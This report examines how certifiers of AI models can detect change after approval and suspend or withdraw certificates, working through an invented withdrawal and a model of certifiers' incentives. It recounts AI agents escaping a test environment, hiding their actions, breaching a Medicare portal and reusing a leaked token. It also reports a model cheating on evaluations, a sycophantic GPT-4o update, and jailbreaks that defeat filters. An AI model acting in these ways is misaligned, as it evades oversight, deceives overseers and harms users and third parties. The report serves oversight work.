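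Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't judge the system without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. This puts the certifier in a stronger position than an IVO under California's signed law, which gives IVOs no right of access. The checklist lists no new AI-specific requirements for suspension or withdrawal.

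A 42001 certificate is a finding about a developer's management system, not about a model. The listed ways of gathering evidence are interviews, observation and reading documents. Auditors may use others, but they are not required to run the model. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a hacking test before each release. If staff run the test, record a worrying score, hold the required meeting and release the model with a documented reason, the management system may pass its audit even if the model is dangerous. Under 42006, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

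The certificate is evidence that the sample the auditors examined met the standard when they visited. It has some value, since a firm with no procedure for testing releases is unlikely to test them well. A rulebook for certifiers is weaker evidence, because it shows only that they can withdraw a certificate. How often they do so has to be judged from the record of other industries.

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

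The European Union's AI Act sets rules for certifying some "high-risk" systems. A notified body, usually a private assessor that an EU state has approved, examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. Under *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and up to four years for the uses that the Act itself lists. The notified body can extend a certificate after a reassessment.

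If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by an appropriate deadline. The notified body sets that deadline, taking proportionality into account. It must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available. The California bills that included decertification guaranteed developers neither reasons nor an appeal.

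Notified bodies must also tell the national authority about every refusal, restriction, suspension and withdrawal, under a rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. The same article requires them to warn other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to take a failed system to a more lenient assessor. It does not require them to tell customers.

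A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes it as a change that may affect whether the system complies, or a change in its intended purpose. A new operating system could qualify. For systems that keep learning after release, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The phrase "may affect" is hard to apply because nobody knows whether new weights affect compliance until somebody tests them.

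The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the rules on notified bodies, which have applied since August 2025, or Article 44, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. Notified bodies therefore already have a duty to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer meet the high-risk requirements, although those requirements do not yet bind anyone. The first withdrawal is unlikely before 2028.

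A system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to avoid describing any update as significant.

Among the uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently go to a notified body for these certificates. CV-screening software also counts as high-risk, but its provider assesses it internally. The general-purpose models behind chatbots need no certificate, but their providers have separate duties, which the Commission enforces.

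The 2026 regulation strengthens control over assessors in one area. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. If that body does the work badly, the Commission can take the job away immediately.

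When a notified body loses its approval altogether, the national authority must assess the impact on the certificates that body issued, according to the text of Article 36 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authority where the provider is based confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Without such a rule, an authority might hesitate to remove a bad certifier because doing so could leave its honest clients without valid certificates.

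### Shorter intervals and changes approved in advance

All of these cycles are slow for a product that changes every two weeks. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, requires more frequent technical testing, at least every three months, though its certificates last a year. By the first section's rough calculation, a finding has a 41% chance of no longer holding after a year, compared with about 12% after three months. Quarterly tests therefore reduce the risk considerably, but only for faults that the tests can detect.

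| Scheme | What it approves | Length of certificate | Checks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | An organisation's management system | Three years | Surveillance audits in years one and two |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | A product, process or service | The scheme decides | The scheme decides; periodic if the client keeps using a mark |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Up to four or five years | Periodic audits of the provider's quality management, at no fixed interval |
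| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | One year | Technical tests at least every three months |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles changes to devices differently. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA guidance of December 2024 applies them to software that uses AI.

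A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner, and its manufacturer plans to add a third. The manufacturer's protocol might require the retrained program to find at least 92% of the strokes in 300 new cases and to do no worse than before on scans from the two older makes. If the FDA accepts the plan and the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a fresh application. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Teaching the program to flag tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

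A certifier could write a similar plan for the assistant in the first section. The plan could allow the arithmetic update if the hacking score did not rise, and the looser filter if few enough dangerous requests got through. Giving the assistant a tool that runs code would require a new assessment. No plan could cover the stranger's prompt, because the developer did not make that change.

The approach suits the stroke program because the program does only one task, and a few hundred scans are good evidence of whether it still works. A general assistant has thousands of uses, so an update can pass the hacking test in the plan and still change how the assistant answers a suicidal teenager. A plan for such a model would have to be narrow or include many more tests than the FDA example needs.

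### One withdrawal, step by step

No published scheme for AI models details every step of withdrawing approval, but existing rules can supply most of them. In an invented example, an assistant called Tern runs on its developer's own computers, and 300 businesses build products on it. A certifier has approved Tern 4 for hacking risk under a scheme based on ISO/IEC 17065. The scheme's test consists of 500 prohibited requests, of which at most 10 (2%) may succeed. All dates and numbers in the example are invented.

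On 20 April the developer loosens a filter after security firms complain. It considers the change minor and does not report it, which breaches the duty in ISO/IEC 17065 to report changes that may affect compliance.

On 3 May, a researcher sends the certifier a prompt that gets past the filter. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the researcher's report is both a complaint, which the certifier must acknowledge, and new information, which it must consider. The certifier tries the prompt from an ordinary customer account, and it works.

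On 5 May the certifier notifies the developer of the complaint. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to pass on a valid complaint "at an appropriate time", so the certifier can try the prompt before the developer can block it. In the notice, the certifier asks for a list of every change since the certificate began and for the filter's records. The certification agreement required by ISO/IEC 17065 gives it the right to see documents and records. The scheme sets its own five-day deadline for a reply, since neither standard supplies one.

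The certifier runs its 500 requests on 8 May, and 60 (12%) succeed. It suspends the certificate on 10 May. Suspension is one of the four responses in ISO/IEC 17065, which also requires someone who did not run the test to make the decision. The certifier gives written reasons, following Article 44 of the AI Act. If the failures occurred only when Tern could run code, the certifier could take the milder step of reducing the certificate's scope, but they also occur when Tern cannot run code.

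The public register changes the same day. Under 17065 the certifier must remove any indication that Tern 4 is still certified, but publishing the register is the scheme's choice. The accreditation body UKAS offers a model for this. Its *Sanctions* points readers to lists of organisations whose accreditation UKAS has suspended or withdrawn, and gives quarterly counts.

The 300 businesses also need to know that the certificate has been withdrawn. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the developer to stop advertising it, but not to tell customers. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply must correct it and inform those who deploy it. The Tern scheme copies that duty into its contract, with a 24-hour deadline for the developer. The contract also lets the certifier write to the businesses itself, because the confidentiality clause in ISO/IEC 17065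 could otherwise stop it from explaining what went wrong.

Corrective action starts when a member of the certifier's staff tells the developer what would end the suspension, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires. In this case, the success rate must be 2% or less by 10 June. The certifier doesn't recommend a particular filter, because ISO/IEC 17065 bars it from consulting for its clients. The developer has to find the cause itself, under a rule from ISO/IEC 17021-1, and it trains a new filter.

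For the retest on 7 June, the certifier writes 500 new requests, since the developer could have fitted its filter to the old ones. This time 21 succeed, or 4.2%, so the filter is much better but still fails. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the retest to follow the same procedure as the original evaluation but does not specify how many requests are enough. If 8 had succeeded, Tern would have passed at 1.6%, although that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 3.1%.

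On 12 June the certifier decides to withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope when a client misses the deadline, and Article 44 leads to the same result. The register now shows "withdrawn", and the businesses get a second notice.

The developer appeals on 20 June, arguing that 15 of the 21 successful requests produced only information found in any textbook. Under 17065, the people who decide the appeal must have taken no part in the case and must not have worked for the developer or advised it in the past two years. The panel accepts 5 of the 15 objections, fewer than the 11 the developer needed. That leaves 16 successes, or 3.2%, and the panel upholds the withdrawal on 14 July.

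Neither the ISO clauses nor Article 44 specifies whether a certificate stays valid during an appeal. If it did stay valid, a developer could gain a month of certified sales by filing a weak appeal. The Tern scheme therefore keeps the certificate invalid until the panel decides, which harms developers whose appeals succeed. A deadline for the panel would limit that harm, but neither ISO standard sets one.

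Reinstatement under 17065 applies to suspended certificates. Had Tern passed on 7 June, the certifier would have restored its certificate and corrected the register. After a withdrawal, the developer has to apply again. Tern's developer does so with a rebuilt filter, 3 of 500 requests succeed, and the new certificate starts on 20 September. The gap stays visible because 17065 does not allow a certificate to be dated before the decision to grant it.

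In this example the public register was wrong for 20 days, from the change on 20 April to the suspension on 10 May. The suspension came that quickly because a researcher wrote to the certifier. Without that letter, an AIUC-1-style test might have caught the fault within three months, and a yearly check might not have caught it until the following spring. As with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, most of the delay would come before anybody noticed the fault.

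### When the weights are public

Suppose the developer had instead published Tern 4's weights, and people had downloaded 40,000 copies by 3 May. Anyone with a copy could run it on their own computer, without the developer's filter, and could fine-tune it until it stopped refusing requests. The developer could not change those copies or find out who had them.

The first step is easier because the certifier can test the model without asking for access. Everyone else can test it too, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice a fault. The later steps are much less effective. Suspension can take the mark off the developer's own download page, but it does not affect the 40,000 copies. Corrective action can only produce a new version, Tern 5, and people who want the dangerous behaviour will keep Tern 4. The retest would then approve Tern 5 while the faulty Tern 4 stays in use.

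Notifying users is also harder because the developer has no customer list. The public register becomes the main way to reach them, so it should keep the entry for Tern 4 permanently and identify the exact file, for instance by a digital fingerprint computed from the weights. A business that checks the register can then switch to another model, though an attacker has no reason to check it.

EU law already partly distinguishes between AI systems that providers control and those they release openly. The 2026 regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and a recital on that ban discusses what providers must do when users get round the safeguards. Corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, such as an open-source release. Providers that keep control, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to follow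 up cases of misuse. This makes sense, since providers can't patch copies on other people's computers, but it means the duty to correct is weakest for openly released systems, which are the hardest to correct.

If a certifier discovers that it was wrong to approve a model with published weights, it can withdraw the certificate, and law-abiding users may stop using the model, but copies will remain. The certifier can compensate only by being stricter before release. It should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, have its own staff fine-tune the model to remove the refusals, and approve it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. This would rule out some models that are quite safe behind a filter.

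## Measurements of how models change after approval

In the Tern example, the certifier learned of the fault because a researcher happened to write in. To depend less on luck, certifiers need triggers, and to choose them they have to know how approved models change and who can notice the changes. Outsiders have measured updates fairly well since 2023, but they know much less about incidents, where most of the information comes from the developer or from people who found the damage by chance.

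### Updates by the developer

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. These included mathematics, medical licensing exams, code and sensitive requests. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

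GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed, but it may not have lost any arithmetic ability, even though its score of 51% on a yes-or-no question is about what guessing would get. A model can also score lower because it no longer works through the steps when asked to, or because it starts giving the same answer every time. The paper identifies a weaker ability to follow instructions as one common factor behind many of the drifts.

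How much this objection matters depends on what the certifier found. If it found that a model *cannot* help with hacking, a drop in the model's score is not reassuring, because a different prompt may bring the ability back. But if it found that customers will get refusals, it approved the behaviour itself, and any change in that behaviour is a reason to re-examine the model.

Later studies also found changes in models whose names had stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The provider can point that name at a newer version. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A certificate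 that identified the product by that name would have covered the model in both tests.

The same review criticizes the earlier drift studies because none stated its resolution, the smallest change it could have detected. Chen and colleagues came closest. They repeated the same questions to the same version and found that its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. If 5% of a model's answers differ between spring and summer, the cause could be an update or ordinary variation in one version's answers. A certifier therefore has to measure how much the approved version's answers vary when questions are repeated before it can interpret any difference from a later version.

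OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 is a clear case of a developer approving a bad version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

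OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in automated evaluations and a limited user trial before release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company gave their doubts too little weight, according to a summary on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. A certifier that reran only the automated tests would presumably have passed the update too. One that checked every three months would probably have missed it, since OpenAI began rolling it back within three days of release. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, a rule a certifier could have asked for in advance.

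The calculation in the first section depends on the chance that any one change makes a certifier's finding false, and the updates to GPT-4o give a very rough estimate of it. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising OpenAI's account, noted that ChatGPT's version of the model had received five major updates since its launch less than a year earlier. That is about one every ten weeks, compared with the one every two weeks assumed in the first section, but it leaves out minor changes. If the April update, which OpenAI withdrew for flattery, was one of the five, the withdrawal rate was one in five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and a rollback for flattery isn't the same as a failed safety finding. A certifier that kept records on fifty updates would have a better estimate.

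Small tests can also make an update look more important than it is. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the weights) with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able models, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also solved an industrial-control simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence because no earlier model had ever solved it.

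### Hosted copies and fine-tuned versions

Several companies may run and sell access to the same published weights, but their copies can differ. For example, a host can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) sent the same prompts to a hosted model and a reference copy, then tested statistically whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model. They also published a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions, so that others could try better tests. When they compared hosted copies of Meta's Llama models with the released weights, 11 of 31 differed detectably.

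A detectable difference may be harmless. The copy might refuse just as many harmful requests and only phrase its answers differently. The result is still useful to a certifier, because it shows that a company serving Llama isn't necessarily serving the model that passed.

The test is weaker against a host that wants to hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) simulated a host that sends some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. With smaller models, the chance of detecting this stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test was set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so a 5% detection rate is no better than chance. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable host, apparently because of the software that ran it, so the test can also flag an honest host.

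A certifier can more simply require the host to show which file it is running, then check that file's digital fingerprint. This works only if the certifier can inspect the host's computers. Otherwise, it must use the statistical test, and for a model with unpublished weights it also needs a reference copy that only the developer can supply.

Certifiers often aren't told when a model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. If customers fine-tune on the developer's computers, the developer can see each job and run the certifier's refusal tests on the resulting model before the customer gets it. Once the weights are public, nobody has to report changes, and the certifier can only exclude modified versions from the certificate.

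### Better tools around an unchanged model

A finding can also stop being true even if the model's weights don't change, because people learn to get more out of the model. Testers can see this by varying how much computing they let the model use, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as the budget rose past 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, according to an account of AISI's results on the blog monkfrom.earth.

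That budget is not large. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a median run in AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same rate, 100 million tokens cost about $230. A certificate should state the testing budget, because a certifier that stops at $50 has only tested what an attacker could do with $50. AISI also warned that better supporting software, more money or human steering could improve on its results, so those results are a minimum.

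The scoring rule can matter more than the budget. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, expresses ability as a time horizon. In outline, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had often cheated, and that the answer depended heavily on how to count the cheating:

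| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a certificate required a horizon below 24 hours, the same model on the same day would pass under the first scoring rule and fail under the others. METR added that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. So two assessments six months apart are comparable only if the certifier keeps its prompts and scoring rules fixed. When it improves them, it has to rescore the old version of the model as well.

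### New models and ageing tests

In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, they multiply by about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)) and by about 10 in twelve months (2^(12/3.6)).

METR measures successive models as companies release them, so this rate doesn't show how quickly a certified model gets more dangerous. New releases do, however, make a certifier's test outdated. For example, if the test's hardest tasks take a person eight hours and the best models have a horizon of four, most attempts at those tasks fail, and the test separates strong models from weak ones. If the best models have a horizon of nearly 13 hours six months later, they pass most of the tasks, and a clear pass then gives the certifier little information about how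 far beyond eight hours a model can go.

METR's estimate of how fast models are improving has changed. In January 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. It also noted that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. A certifier that used the January figure to schedule new tests would have been late by the autumn.

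Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time-horizon charts exaggerate what models can do at work. Tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real jobs, and data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest much shorter horizons. Naam may well be right about jobs, but a certifier's tests are also mostly of this tidy, machine-marked kind, so they will become outdated at roughly the benchmark's pace even if offices change more slowly.

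AISI's Zero Energy test became outdated almost at once. AISI spent five months building the simulated company network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To solve the test, a model had to find its own route to administrative control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these newer models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

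The absolute result needs some discounting because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But that error alone can hardly explain why one generation always got in when the previous one never did.

The same step looks less abrupt on another measurement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Zero Energy has one final goal, so a model that nearly reaches it scores the same as one that gets nowhere. A certifier that had used only Zero Energy in the summer would have recorded a zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and had no warning about the next version. Partial scores give a certifier more information. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI also counted steps,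 and Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32.

This would justify reassessing any product whose developer replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, and the certifier would have to retire the old test. It would not justify withdrawing Sol's own certificate, because that model has not changed. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further and told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

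### Weaknesses that users find

A certifier can test a new version of a model, but outsiders can also find jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards, when the product has not changed and there is no new version to test.

Developers test their models against jailbreaks they already know. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses regression testing, rerunning attacks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer work. On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set can't include jailbreaks that haven't been discovered yet, so a certifier should expect a model to do worse on new attacks than on those its developer has collected.

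One way to catch new problems is to study how people use a model after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which reasoning models examine users' responses to ChatGPT to detect failures and work out what went wrong. The method suits failures that annoy users. Someone who asked for help with a crime and got it has no reason to object, so the most dangerous jailbreaks may leave the fewest traces in users' reactions. A certifier would also need contractual access to the conversations, which otherwise only the developer has.

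Outsiders can study models without the developers' cooperation by using conversations that users publish. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, in which researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour. Because users tend to post startling conversations, 698 in 180,000 is not a failure rate. A certifier could use such a collection to find problems to investigate, but not to decide whether a model still meets a 2% limit.

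### Incidents and the developer's own disclosure

An incident seems the most obvious trigger, and most proposals rely on the developer to report it. Events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how that reporting would work.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network. OpenAI published a fuller report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated separately. Some of the agents had tried to conceal their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both later described more than they had at first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

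Other cases became public because outsiders found them. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, going back to mid-May. OpenAI had learned of the problem weeks before it became public, according to a Reuters report that Calcalist summarises. The company had chosen not to disclose it because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) then described traces of the agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, on text-sharing sites where they had exchanged more than 100 messages, and in Vanderbilt University's public web statistics.

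By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of the June incidents was a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If a certification scheme had required developers to report unauthorised access by an agent within 72 hours of learning of it, the Hugging Face case would probably have been reported within days of discovery. In the wiki case, the company knew about the event but decided it was not different enough to publish, so the rule would have applied only if the scheme's definition covered thousands of edits to a public wiki. In the Medicare case, the government waited about three months to be told. Either OpenAI noticed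 late or it reported late, and a 72-hour rule helps only with late reporting. In all three cases, the rule would have depended on somebody inside the company noticing the event, recognising it as reportable and telling the right people.

Some of these incidents happened during internal tests with reduced safeguards, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A certificate covers a released version with its safeguards on, so a developer could correctly argue that such an incident does not contradict it. A scheme would have to require the certifier to review a model's certificate after an incident involving any model in the same family, even if the review leaves the certificate in place.

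Counting reported incidents would be a bad way to decide whether to withdraw a model's approval. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's own safety documents and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably has more entries because it published more detail. Withdrawing certificates after a given number of reports would encourage developers to report fewer incidents.

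It is easier to enforce a rule that developers keep evidence than a rule that they report their own failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. If the contract includes this requirement, a certifier that receives a tip from an outsider can check the logs itself. The logs have to be kept where the agents can't access them, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with company systems.

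Certifiers can also test the model themselves. OpenAI reports that in one of AISI's hacking evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside internet services and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. AISI judged these actions unsanctioned. It could see for itself that the model goes beyond its instructions, without waiting for the developer to report it, but a test lasting a few days will miss whatever happens during the rest of the year.

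### How many prompts a check needs

Most of the triggers described so far lead to a retest, and the size of that retest determines which changes the certifier can detect.

Suppose an assistant complied with 1% of prohibited requests when the certifier approved it, and an update raises the rate to 2%. The certifier gives each version *n* different prompts and compares the rates. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). The standard approximation is

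*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02 this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. Even then the certifier misses one doubling in five.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the change the certifier wants to detect. About 100 prompts would have been enough to detect Tern's jump from 2% to 12%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which could matter a great deal if the requests concern biological weapons, takes about 23,500. The Tern scheme's 500 prompts would have had roughly a one in four chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%.

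Testing requires more prompts when the certificate covers several risks. With 20 categories of prohibited request, each tested at the 5% level, an update that changed nothing has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of raising at least one false alarm. The certifier can bring that back to about 5% by using a stricter threshold in each category, but this raises the requirement to about 4,400 prompts per category, or 88,000 per version, and somebody has to judge the answers. The prompts also have to be varied, because asking one question 4,400 times only measures how the model responds to that question.

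Few certifiers could afford to run the full test on every fortnightly update. They could instead screen each update with a few hundred prompts, which is enough to detect a collapse like Tern's, and keep the full test for scheduled checks and for the triggers in the table. Certifiers should store the approved version's answers, since the developer may retire that version before the comparison.

| Kind of change | Trigger | Way to detect it | Weakness of that way |
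|---|---|---|---|
| Developer updates the model | Any new version, including one under an old name | Notice from the developer; repeated prompts compared with stored answers | Small tests miss small changes, and automated tests missed the GPT-4o problem |
| Hosted copy differs from the approved one | A new host, or a failed comparison with the reference copy | File fingerprint; statistical comparison of answers | Fingerprints need access; comparisons miss partial substitution and can accuse honest hosts |
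| Fine-tuning | Each fine-tuning job on the developer's computers | Refusal tests on the new version before the customer gets it | Nobody sees what people do with published weights |
| Better tools and prompting | A new tool; a published technique; a large fall in the cost of computing | Retest the same weights with a larger budget and current tools | The result is only a minimum, and it changes with the scoring rule |
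| Newer models outgrow the test | A new model passes nearly every task, or a fixed date passes | Partial scores on several tests of different difficulty | A test with one final goal can go from never to always in one generation |
| Users find a weakness | A credible report of a working jailbreak | Open reporting channel; searches of public transcripts; the developer's analysis of user reactions | Satisfied attackers don't complain, and public posts give no failure rate |
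| Incident | Unauthorised action by any model in the same family, including in internal tests | Developer's report; outside researchers; the certifier's access to logs | The developer must notice and decide to report; agents may hide their actions |

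## Theory and experiments on certifiers paid by those they certify

A certifier can run the right test, see a model fail and still leave the certificate in force. It loses money immediately if it withdraws the certificate, but suffers for staying silent only if harm follows and somebody finds out what it knew. Economists have modelled similar choices, and a team of them ran a two-year experiment on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

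### The certifier's choice

Suppose a certifier discovers that a model it approved no longer meets its standard. Withdrawing the certificate has two costs:

- *F*, the profit it loses when the developer leaves, plus any it loses from other clients who now prefer a more lenient certifier
- *A*, the cost of admitting that its approval was wrong, such as a damaged reputation

If it stays silent, its expected loss depends on three quantities:

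- *h*, the chance that the fault causes serious harm while the certificate is in force
- *t*, the chance that investigators then trace the harm to the certifier's silence
- *L*, what the certifier loses if they do, such as its licence

A certifier that cares only about money withdraws the certificate if

*F* + *A* < *h* × *t* × *L*

In an invented example, a large certifier with many clients learned of the fault from an outside researcher's email. A small certifier found the fault in its own test, nobody else knows about it, and the developer is its main client.

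| | Large certifier | Small certifier |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, lost profit | $300,000 | $4 million |
| *A*, cost of admitting the error | $200,000 | $1 million |
| *h*, chance of harm | 5% | 2% |
| *t*, chance of tracing it | 60% | 25% |
| *L*, loss if traced | $30 million | $10 million |
| Cost of withdrawing | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Expected cost of silence | $900,000 | $50,000 |
| Decision | Withdraws | Stays silent |

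Heavier penalties would hardly change the small certifier's decision. At those odds, *L* would have to exceed $1 billion, and a company worth $10 million can't lose more than $10 million. Changing its decision would take a smaller *F* or a larger *t*.

A certifier also has more reason to stay silent when it doubts that a fault is real. If the large certifier is only 50% sure, its expected cost of silence falls to $450,000, but the client will leave over a withdrawal whether or not the fault is real. Suspension helps here because it costs the certifier less than withdrawal and is less of an admission.

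People who work for certifiers might withdraw a certificate because somebody could get hurt. The inequality leaves out this motive, so it shows how much money they would have to give up to act on it. At the small certifier, that is nearly $5 million.

### When harm costs a certifier its licence

Several bills would allow or require the government to revoke a certifier's licence when a model it approved causes harm. Before approval, this rule gives the certifier a good reason to assess the model carefully. Suppose the licence is worth $30 million, and the state can prove a model's part in a harmful event 30% of the time, since attackers use many tools and victims may not know which one mattered. A thorough assessment costs $200,000 more than a quick one and cuts the chance of harm from 4% to 1%. It therefore reduces the certifier's expected loss by 3% × 30% × $30 million, or $270,000, which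 is more than its extra cost.

After approval, the same rule can have the opposite effect. The certifier knows of a fault that has a 4% chance of causing harm. If it says nothing, its expected loss is 4% × 30% × $30 million, or $360,000. If it withdraws the certificate, some customers stop using the model and the chance of harm falls to 2%. But the withdrawal notice explains what was wrong with the model, so the state's chance of proving its case rises to, say, 90%, and the expected loss rises to $540,000. Withdrawal makes the public safer but leaves the certifier $180,000 worse off, before counting *F* and *A*.

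This result depends on whether the rule still applies to a model after decertification, which the 2025 wording of SB 813 left unclear. If withdrawal cleared the certifier completely, the rule would give it a $360,000 incentive to withdraw approval. But the certifier could then approve models carelessly and withdraw approval at the first sign of trouble.

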